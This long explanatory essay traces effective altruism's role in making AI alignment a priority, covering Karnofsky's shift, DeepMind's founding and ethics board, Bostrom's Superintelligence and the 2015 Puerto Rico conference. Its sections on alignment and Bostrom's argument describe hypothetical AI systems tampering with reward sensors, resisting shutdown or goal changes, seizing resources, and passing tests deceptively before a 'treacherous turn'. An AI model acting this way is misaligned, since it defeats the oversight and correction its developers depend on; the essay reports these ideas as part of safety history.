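# Effective altruism's influence on AI alignment becoming a priority at AI companies and universities

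## Effective altruism, AI alignment and how to judge influence

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement that took its name in 2011. Its members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, and they direct money and careers accordingly. In the early 2010s few AI companies or university departments worked on alignment. By 2026 the leading companies employed people to work on it, and it was a popular research subject in computer science. Effective altruists funded alignment research, recruited people into it and argued for it. Others did too, and how much of the change came from effective altruists is still in dispute.

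The dispute is now partly political. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, described a series of attacks on the movement by US officials, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and noted that many of its adherents work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments have also taken up the subject of AI risk. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to the advisory panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts reviewed the evidence.

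### What alignment means

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns a point for every gram of dirt it picks up. Its owner wants a clean floor, but the robot can earn more points by emptying its dustbin onto the carpet and collecting the same dirt again. The software is doing well at what it was programmed to do, which is to maximize a measurable stand-in for what the owner wanted.

In a vacuum cleaner, this fault is a nuisance and easy to fix. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety, explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) why it might be worse in a more capable system. He started with a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by maximising its score, which it could only do by playing well. He pointed out that a more capable program with access to the real world could alter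 the sensor that reports its reward so that it always reads the maximum, then keep anyone from switching the program off. This would be a formally correct solution to the problem its designers set, and testing might not reveal it, because only a sophisticated system could find the trick and carry it out.

Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI for the same funder, described misalignment risk in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) as a question of whether AI systems will reliably do what people want. A terrorist with an obedient AI system is a different kind of danger, which alignment alone would not remove.

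AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the term should cover any research aimed at reducing harm from AI systems, including harm from biased algorithms and invasions of privacy. They also show that people in the field often use it more narrowly, for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Effective altruists have concentrated on catastrophes, so their share of AI safety work, and therefore their influence on the field, looks larger under the narrow definition.

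### How effective altruists choose causes

The movement first focused on poverty and disease. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had both worked at hedge funds, started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that could show results. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011 with advice on careers. These two groups wanted an umbrella body so that they could take on paid staff. According to the *Timeline of effective altruism*, they voted on its name on 5 December 2011 and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". The movement took its name from this body, though the phrase "effective altruism" only came into prominent use in 2013.

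Unlike most donors, effective altruists compare whole causes as well as charities. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), a sociological study based on interviews and documents, describes the three criteria they typically use. Importance is the size of the problem. Tractability is how much difference extra effort would make. Neglectedness is how little other people are already doing, and it matters because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. The aim is to estimate what the next donation would achieve, which can differ greatly from what the average donation has achieved. Malaria nets and deworming pills scored well because they are cheap, target diseases that affect enormous numbers of people, and seemed to have strong evidence behind them.

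AI risk became a priority for effective altruists largely because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If, for example, 100 billion people will live in the future provided humanity avoids extinction, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 100,000 lives in expectation. If the future population is large enough, almost nothing done for people alive today can compete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an argument of this kind in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, which concluded that a utilitarian should above all try to minimise existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

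AI was also neglected, at least by philanthropists. In 2015, the two best-known institutes working on it still had budgets of only about $1 million a year each, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* estimates. The case for AI was weakest on tractability, because nobody could say with much confidence what would help. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruists justified the spending mainly by its possible reward.

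Many effective altruists disliked the movement's shift from causes such as bed nets towards AI and other existential risks. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work on poverty inspired many of them, expressed reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty. One person whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed said the expected values in longtermist reasoning "are kind of like magic numbers". A researcher at Open Philanthropy told them that the movement's leaders had moved towards existential risk in a way that might feel out of touch to everyone else.

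### Older groups with the same worry

Nor did effective altruists discover the problem. Three groups were there before them, and people often fold all three into "EA".

The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who argued that a machine much more intelligent than humans would be catastrophic unless somebody designed its goals with great care. The rationalist community grew around Yudkowsky's writing. Its members met on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and cared mainly about reasoning well. At Oxford, Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute, where academics studied many kinds of existential risk.

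In 2007, people including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman introduced Karnofsky to Yudkowsky's ideas. In a 2016 retrospective for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he calls them "pre-effective-altruists". The phrase "effective altruism" did not exist yet, and altruism did not seem to him to be their main interest. He recalls that people rarely discussed charity on LessWrong until 2010, when someone posted an essay on giving well and the site ran a contest for the best article on efficient charity.

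The money also came from elsewhere. According to notes of an interview Karnofsky (2011) conducted with the Singularity Institute, its income over the previous year was $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also donated. The ideas had already reached at least one AI company. In May 2011, seven months before the vote on the name, Tallinn told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, who led work on artificial general intelligence at Google, had urged AI developers at a conference in Oxford to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right" (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

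The groups merged considerably afterwards. Nick Beckstead voted on the name in 2011, worked at Bostrom's institute, and then joined Karnofsky's staff. But any claim about credit depends on the order of events. When Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that attention to AI risk had been "significantly (though not exclusively) due to people in the effective altruism community", he was using the label for the whole crowd he had met since 2007, including MIRI and Bostrom's circle. Someone who reserves the label for the movement of Ord, MacAskill and GiveWell would have to give it much less credit for the early years.

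### Karnofsky's change of mind

Effective altruists who had started with global poverty needed persuading that AI should be one of their priorities. Karnofsky left the fullest record of how one of them changed his mind, and his case matters more because of the money he later directed.

After he met Vassar, GiveWell (2010) published his view that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and deserved serious discussion, but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In the February 2011 interview, he told the institute's staff that he accepted many of their controversial premises, but he doubted that they had "the right team or the right approach". He saw few patents, commercial products or relevant publications. The staff had no immediate plans for extra money.

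Some accounts conflate this interview with GiveWell's refusal to recommend the Singularity Institute, published a year later. Karnofsky (2012) explained the refusal at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012.

Karnofsky also objected to the institute's central project. Yudkowsky's colleagues hoped to develop a theory for giving a superintelligent machine "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky replied that even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked such a theory and found no flaws, switching the machine on would still have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. Cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong, even after decades of practice, and there would be no chance to experiment before switching on a superintelligent machine.

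Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best option and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the answer itself. Since programmers can nearly always separate the calculating from the acting, he expected advanced AI to arrive as a tool, and he feared that the institute was steering people towards the more dangerous design. He also considered its whole scenario too specific, and believed there was an over 90 per cent chance that its idea of Friendliness would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

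The institute had won few impressive endorsements and, in Karnofsky's view, overrated its own rationality. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, when its annual budget was $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and largely agreed with the complaints about past competence. Three years later he was working for Karnofsky. Karnofsky also rejected the argument, sometimes made by supporters, that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation, and he noted that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too. But in the same post he called reducing existential risk a promising field for philanthropy, and he advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations.

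His view changed over the next three years, mostly because he came to interpret experts' silence differently. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists who ignored the institute had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have an answer to it. He and his staff began a formal investigation in January 2014 and interviewed senior computer scientists, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook.

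Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and a conference in Puerto Rico followed in January 2015. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release, thought its message was very close to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. He was wrong about the reception, as Russell publicly agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the critics' arguments weak, and none of them used his distinction between tools and agents. Progress in the field also undercut that distinction. Deep learning and reinforcement learning produced systems whose workings people could not easily inspect, and reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools.

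Karnofsky was also influenced in less direct ways. MIRI had become better run, and he had grown closer to effective altruists in general and more inclined to trust arguments they took seriously. He shared a house with Beckstead and conceded that his social circle had played a part. He judged that part minor, though people are not always good judges of such influences.

Open Philanthropy committed to AI risk in steps. In early 2015 it still ranked biosecurity first among catastrophic risks, and its staff were unsure whether AI needed their money after Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research. That year it made its first AI grant, of $1.2 million, and hired Dewey, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky declared AI risk a major priority for 2016, meaning chiefly that senior staff would spend time on it. AI had no grant target that year,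 while biosecurity, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform each had a target of at least $10 million.

In May 2016 he made the case using the movement's three criteria. On importance, he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that caused a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. On neglectedness, he found a handful of small organisations, most connected to effective altruism and few with much experience of mainstream machine learning. Tractability had long been his main reservation, but he now thought researchers could start work immediately on problems such as the tampered reward sensor, and that a funder could at least increase the number of people who understood them.

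Karnofsky had partly tested the plan on outsiders. His team asked 35 AI researchers to talk and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but several well-known researchers they suspected were sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

The organisation behind these decisions has changed its name several times. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project within GiveWell. A note added to GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014) records that it became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014. It was then a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, the former journalist Cari Tuna. Their fortune has supplied most of its funds. In 2017 Karnofsky announced that it would separate from GiveWell, and in November 2025 it became Coefficient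 Giving.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Karnofsky's story already contains most of the difficulties in judging what effective altruists changed elsewhere. Four questions help with each case, from the founding of DeepMind to Anthropic's stock market listing: whether EA-linked people acted before the change, whether the decision-makers credit them, what share of the money or staff was EA-linked, and who else was likely to act.

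If a company cared about alignment before effective altruism existed, the movement did not give it the idea. But coming first does not prove influence. The Singularity Institute argued its case to Karnofsky for years without persuading him. His view shifted when an Oxford professor made much the same case and respected scientists treated it as reasonable.

Testimony from the people who made the decisions is better evidence, since they know things that outsiders can't reconstruct, but it can overstate or understate the movement's influence. Members of a movement tend to notice its successes, as Karnofsky may have done when he counted attention to AI risk among effective altruists' accomplishments. People who run AI companies now have reasons to play down the connection, because Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's most famous donor, is in disgrace and officials in Washington are denouncing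 effective altruism.

Effective altruism's share of the money and people is easier to check, and it can quickly show that a claim is exaggerated. Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million in 2015, for example, was about an eighth of what Musk had already pledged. But a small grant made when nobody else will fund the work can matter more than a large one made later. A large share can also overstate influence if EA-linked money replaced money that others would have given.

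The remaining question, what would have happened had effective altruists not acted, is the hardest to settle and the most important. Their influence is usually a matter of degree. They might have brought a development forward by three years, or changed which problems researchers worked on, even if the development would eventually have happened without them. In 2016 Karnofsky acknowledged that well-funded AI laboratories and many researchers were already interested in reducing the risks, and that they might end up doing all the relevant work, making his own programme unnecessary.

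One rival explanation is that AI scientists became worried independently of effective altruism. Russell is the obvious candidate. Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, is harder to classify. In the 2011 conversation with Tallinn, he doubted that "friendly AI" was a useful concept, and by 2015 he was both a research scientist at the Chinese company Baidu and a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy.

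Commercial pressure is another possible reason AI companies made alignment a priority. A company can't sell an assistant that ignores its instructions, so it has to work on something close to alignment whatever its staff think about extinction. Karnofsky made a similar argument in 2012, when he declined to recommend the Singularity Institute for funding. He observed that programmers could only judge how intelligent Apple's assistant Siri was by how helpful it was to people, so "Friendliness" might be built into any successful product as a matter of course.

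The last is the surprise of rapid progress in AI. As AI systems began to do things that had seemed decades away, people who had never read Bostrom or met an effective altruist could reach their own conclusions about the technology. Karnofsky named the excitement around deep learning as one reason he changed his mind.

These explanations can all be true, and effective altruists may have contributed to the other causes, for instance by paying scientists who were already worried. But the explanations predict different things. If commerce was decisive, alignment work should concentrate on techniques that improve products, and companies without EA-linked staff should do it too. If progress in AI was decisive, hiring and funding should jump after striking new systems appear, regardless of who had been campaigning beforehand. If scientists' own worries were enough, the first to act should have reached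 their views without help from Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the movement. The best evidence of effective altruism's influence would be work that its donors funded, or its recruits took up, while all of those other pressures were still weak.

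## DeepMind: a company whose founders already had the concern

Google's main AI laboratory began as a London start-up called DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in November 2010, about a year before effective altruism had a name. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. Legg already thought such a program might be catastrophic.

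### What Legg believed

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is mostly mathematics about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter had described some years earlier. AIXI weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed, then picks the actions that should bring the most reward. Nobody can build it, because it needs infinite computing power, but theorists can use it to prove things about an extremely intelligent machine. Legg also asked in the thesis what superintelligent machines would mean for the world and whether the topic deserved more study. The Singularity Institute's Canadian arm awarded him a $10,000 prize.

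Some time after finishing his thesis, Legg told an interviewer that he would like to make "a significant contribution to AI safety", but that the problem was very tricky and he wasn't expecting much. He thought AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s and that the risks would start to matter in practice after that (Despres, *Interview with Shane Legg*).

On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at a London meeting of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Wood wrote up the final slide two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009). Legg predicted that by the early 2020s researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would be building AGI modelled on the brain, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times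 faster than a good desktop machine. But there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" of the kind Yudkowsky wanted.

Legg shared Yudkowsky's worry but disagreed with his solution. In 2009, a year before he co-founded DeepMind to build AGI, he complained on his blog that the Singularity Institute seemed to want one centrally coordinated project, working towards a design it could prove safe. He thought that betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", would almost certainly fail. He would have preferred something like a venture capital firm that backed several AGI teams and dropped the ones that stalled. The organisation would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then concentrate on making the leading design safe once a team made serious progress.

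In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast he told TIME he first made more than two decades ago. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the century's biggest risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. But he doubted that anyone could get far with an abstract theory of safety before understanding how AGI would work.

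It is hard to tell how much of Legg's concern came from Yudkowsky. The worry about controlling AI was much older. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But Legg's talk of "Friendly AI" suggests that he had read Yudkowsky closely.

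Legg can't have got the concern from effective altruists. Giving What We Can started only in 2009 and focused on poverty. Karnofsky wrote GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) five months before DeepMind's founding, and all he knew about the issue then came from two blogs and conversations with the Singularity Institute's president. Effective altruism became controversial much later, so Legg had no reason at the time to hide its influence on him.

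### The Singularity Summit and the first investors

Hassabis was a chess prodigy who designed video games and then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. A friend from his student days recalled that at 20 he was already planning a career in AI. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine investigation by Hodson based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco. He spoke there in August 2010, but he mainly wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the event.

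Accounts differ on how Hassabis got Thiel's investment. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) retells a New York Times story about a party at Thiel's house, where Hassabis caught Thiel's interest by talking about chess and how the bishop and the knight have the same value but very different strengths. Both stories could be true. If Yudkowsky did make the introduction, then he, who was deeply worried about AGI, helped one of the first serious attempts to build it get funding. Critics later charged more broadly that people worried about AI had started the race they feared.

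Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised. He doesn't seem to have done it for safety. As Hodson notes, Thiel had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the moment when machines begin rapidly improving themselves, would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up, because he thought the economy needed the new technology. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on LessWrong, adds that he liked the investment partly because so few people agreed with it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing in DeepMind, which he considered too expensive and too mainstream.

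Jaan Tallinn did care about safety, but he invested later and owned much less. His fund skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company, according to Tallinn, who was correcting the description of him and Thiel as DeepMind's founding investors. In his 2011 notes with Karnofsky, he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and said he had first heard of the problem from the Singularity Institute. He wanted many more research groups, commercial or not, that took safety seriously, and knew of only two to five (Karnofsky and Tallinn). He also thought that an AGI would be less dangerous if its developers already understood the risks. Investing in DeepMind fits that reasoning, though he was talking about AI groups in general.

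The Singularity Institute's network gave DeepMind introductions and most of its initial funding, but the main investor wanted AGI sooner. The founders weren't typical members of that network either. Legg told Despres that he didn't know much about extropians, an early group of transhumanists, and was unsure about the idea of a singularity. The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby as writing that "Hassabis was never part of the Singularity crowd". But Hassabis shared that crowd's assumption that a single project would have the best chance of building AGI safely. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, rather as the Manhattan Project had done.

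Without Thiel, Hassabis might have found other backers two or three years later. He had been preparing for DeepMind for more than a decade, and by early 2014 Google, Facebook and Elon Musk had all tried to buy it. However, part of that interest came from what DeepMind had achieved with Thiel's money. A later start might also have left the best researchers working elsewhere, since one of DeepMind's main advantages was that it began hiring early.

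### The ethics board

The founders' concern affected the terms when they sold the company to Google in January 2014. Hodson and *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to AI risk from about two years later, both say the deal included a promise of an ethics board. Hodson gives the price as $600 million, while *Superintelligence FAQ* gives it as $400 million. According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's history, Suleyman pushed hardest for the board. Hassabis mostly wanted Google's computing power, and he had turned down more money from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

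Hodson found that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Under the contract, the ethics board would control the core technology of any AGI DeepMind created. One of his sources said the arrangement had solid legal backing and wasn't a cosmetic concession. Another said all three founders sat on the board. The companies never published a list of its members.

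This is better evidence of the founders' sincerity than anything Legg said in interviews. A start-up that only wanted to sound responsible would probably not have spent months asking its buyer to give up control of the most valuable thing it might ever make. The founders negotiated the deal in 2013, when the phrase "effective altruism" was just catching on and Karnofsky had not yet decided to fund AI safety.

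The arrangement did not work as they had hoped. Mallaby describes a safety board meeting at SpaceX to which Hassabis had invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then, in Mallaby's telling, used what they had learned to help start a rival, OpenAI, which made Hassabis furious.

Google also gradually took more control. DeepMind had set up a health division under Suleyman and appointed an independent panel to oversee it. In 2016, Suleyman promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. One panel member quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight. In November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contracts would move without the hospitals' consent.

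The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more legal independence, and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in 2023.

In 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the government wanted, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the agreement and resigned when he failed. A commentary on his departure, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, points out that Hassabis had sold the company on condition that nothing like this would happen. That August, Google announced that Hassabis would hand over day-to-day control of the laboratory (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026).

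### The safety team

In the early 2010s, researchers who wanted to work on alignment had few places to go. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes DeepMind as one of the homes they found, with more money, time and prestige than universities could offer them. (Transformer is a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.)

The company's early safety work included a collaboration with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper about off switches. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a bigger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, someone switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot therefore earns less from its trips outside and may learn to stay indoors, although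 its owner only wanted to keep it dry. A more capable machine might learn to prevent people from reaching the switch. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, already avoids this bias in the long run, and that another method can avoid it with a small change.

This mathematical result about simple learners was far from being usable in a commercial product. A year later, Legg and Jan Leike of DeepMind worked with OpenAI researchers on a more practical paper about training AI systems from human preferences.

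Several people who became prominent in DeepMind's safety work came through institutions with ties to effective altruism:

- Leike had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.
- Victoria Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.
- Rohin Shah, who came to lead the team working on AGI safety and alignment, took his doctorate at a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to launch.
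- Allan Dafoe, who works on governance, had run a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute.

Four careers can't show what share of the team had links to EA, and these links vary in strength. Bostrom's institute, for instance, was older than effective altruism, and someone could work there without joining the movement.

DeepMind also had a source of safety researchers that owed little to effective altruism. Hutter, whose AIXI theory was the subject of Legg's thesis, supervised the doctorates of Leike and of Tom Everitt, another of the company's early alignment researchers. The theory leads naturally to questions about alignment, such as whether an agent would tamper with its own reward signal, so people who studied such agents could see the problem without effective altruism's help. Anca Dragan, who became head of the company's wider safety and alignment organisation, was already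 an established robotics professor at Berkeley, though she also had ties to the centre where Shah studied.

DeepMind's AGI safety team reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. This growth followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, as one would expect if progress in AI were driving companies to hire. But the team also needed suitable people to hire, and by then effective altruists had spent years paying for students and young researchers to learn about alignment.

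In 2025 Shah, Legg, Dragan and many colleagues set out the company's plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They divide the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes, and harms that arise from many people and systems interacting. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and propose two defences against misalignment. The company would first try to train a model that does what people intend, partly by using AI to help humans check work too hard for them to judge alone. It would then monitor the model and restrict its access to other systems, in case the training had failed. This resembles the approach Legg suggested in 2009, in which researchers would fit safety measures to the kind of AI that someone had actually built.

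From around 2022, as DeepMind and OpenAI turned to commercial products, both tightened control over what staff could publish, according to Transformer. In late 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Hassabis has looked to government for some of the oversight that the ethics board was supposed to provide, and in 2026 he called for a US standards body for the most advanced AI companies, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers.

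The Singularity Institute's network found DeepMind an investor and perhaps sharpened a concern that Legg had largely worked out for himself. Effective altruists later helped to train and pay some of the people who worked on that concern. People sometimes credit DeepMind's founding to rationalists and transhumanists and its later safety staff to effective altruists, which gets the order right but gives both groups a little too much credit. With Legg among the founders and Hutter's students available, DeepMind would very probably have had an alignment team anyway, though perhaps a smaller one that relied more on the mathematics of AIXI.

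## Superintelligence and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference

Before 2014, people who worried about machines escaping human control mostly discussed it on blogs and at gatherings like the Singularity Summit. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in July 2014, put the argument into a form that professors and chief executives would read. Within a year, thousands of people had signed an open letter on AI safety, and 37 research teams were sharing about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk.

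### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom first asks how fast a machine might overtake humans. He defines the rate at which its intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it, divided by how hard further improvement is. While humans do the improving, the effort grows slowly. Once the machine does most of its own research, the effort grows along with its intelligence. If improvement doesn't get harder, the machine's intelligence then grows exponentially. If improvement gets harder faster than the effort grows, progress slows. Bostrom thinks a transition lasting decades is unlikely, so people might have little time to correct mistakes.

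Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might still have a foolish one. His best-known example, which Timelines Wiki traces to a 2003 paper of his, is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand that humans find this pointless, but that would give it no reason to stop unless its goal already took account of what humans think.

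The next step draws on *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Certain intermediate goals help a machine achieve almost any final goal. A machine built to make paperclips cannot make them while switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. If its programmers gave it a more sensible goal, it would make fewer paperclips, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. More energy and raw material would let it make more paperclips, so it also has a reason to take what people are using. The same reasoning applies if the machine's goal is to prove theorems or cure cancer. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, and it means that a machine could be dangerous without any malice.

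A better goal would be hard to specify, as with the robot vacuum cleaner. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins.

Bostrom argued that tests could mislead engineers, who would normally test a machine and fix whatever went wrong. A weak machine with a bad goal has good reason to cooperate, because its makers would shut it down if it didn't. It would therefore pass the same tests as a safe machine and stop cooperating only once it was strong enough to get its way, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. By then it would also resist having its goal changed. He expected confining a superintelligent machine to work only for a while, so people had to learn how to give it the right goals before they built it.

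The argument depends on several claims, and a sceptic needs to refute only one. If progress is gradual, for example, researchers can learn from many small failures. The argument also assumes a machine that pursues a fixed goal single-mindedly, which does not obviously describe the deep learning systems that came later. But Bostrom needed only a reasonable chance of being right to show that the problem deserved more than the handful of people then working on it.

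### Readers in technology

Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 Bill Gates said in an online question session that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned about superintelligence. A month later Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By the end of the year Altman and Musk had co-founded OpenAI.

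Musk was worried about AI before *Superintelligence* came out. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, mainly to keep an eye on a technology that might be dangerous. That spring, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek had published an article warning that people were not taking superintelligent machines seriously enough. Bostrom gave these people, who were already concerned, a careful book to point to, which was more useful with other scientists than a tweet or a newspaper article.

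### Three days in San Juan

Tegmark, who teaches at MIT, had helped to found the Future of Life Institute in 2014. His co-founders included Krakovna and the DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn. Almost everyone at the institute was a volunteer. Its first big project was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it "single handedly", according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

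The organisers chose carefully whom to invite. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the institute's page on the event, lists a scientific committee that included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, and Russell. The 79 participants included Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist. No journalists attended, and participants could not share each other's remarks without permission.

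The first day's talks covered law, economics, the path to human-level AI and its long-term future, and the whole afternoon session was about jobs. A session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" followed on the second afternoon. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the panel. *Artificial Intelligence Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (Wired, 2015) presented it as remarkable that someone as famous as Musk was speaking at a kind of meeting that had long belonged to "obscure academics".

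A small minority of the attendees were effective altruists, including Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy and Toby Ord. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, three young researchers who already moved in effective altruist or rationalist circles, also attended.

The open letter that followed was mild, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" without mentioning extinction or superintelligence. Its central demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", is close to a definition of alignment. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists DeepMind's founders, Norvig, Horvitz, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the first 70 or so signatories. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine of the main American AI society printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*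 (2015), and about 8,600 had signed by the end of the year.

People could sign the letter without accepting Bostrom's argument. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, signed it and later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. The letter's main effect was to make the subject respectable. A young researcher who wanted to work on AI safety could now show a supervisor that Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, had both called for such work.

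### What the critics said

Several prominent researchers thought the alarm about AI was silly or harmful. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in late 2014 that it was a mistake to worry that malevolent AI would be developed in the next few hundred years.

Russell replied on Edge, a website where scientists debate big questions, with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell added that household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values, so research on values was worth doing even if superintelligence was far off. His reply shows that confident experts can be wrong, but it gives no reason to expect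 superintelligence soon.

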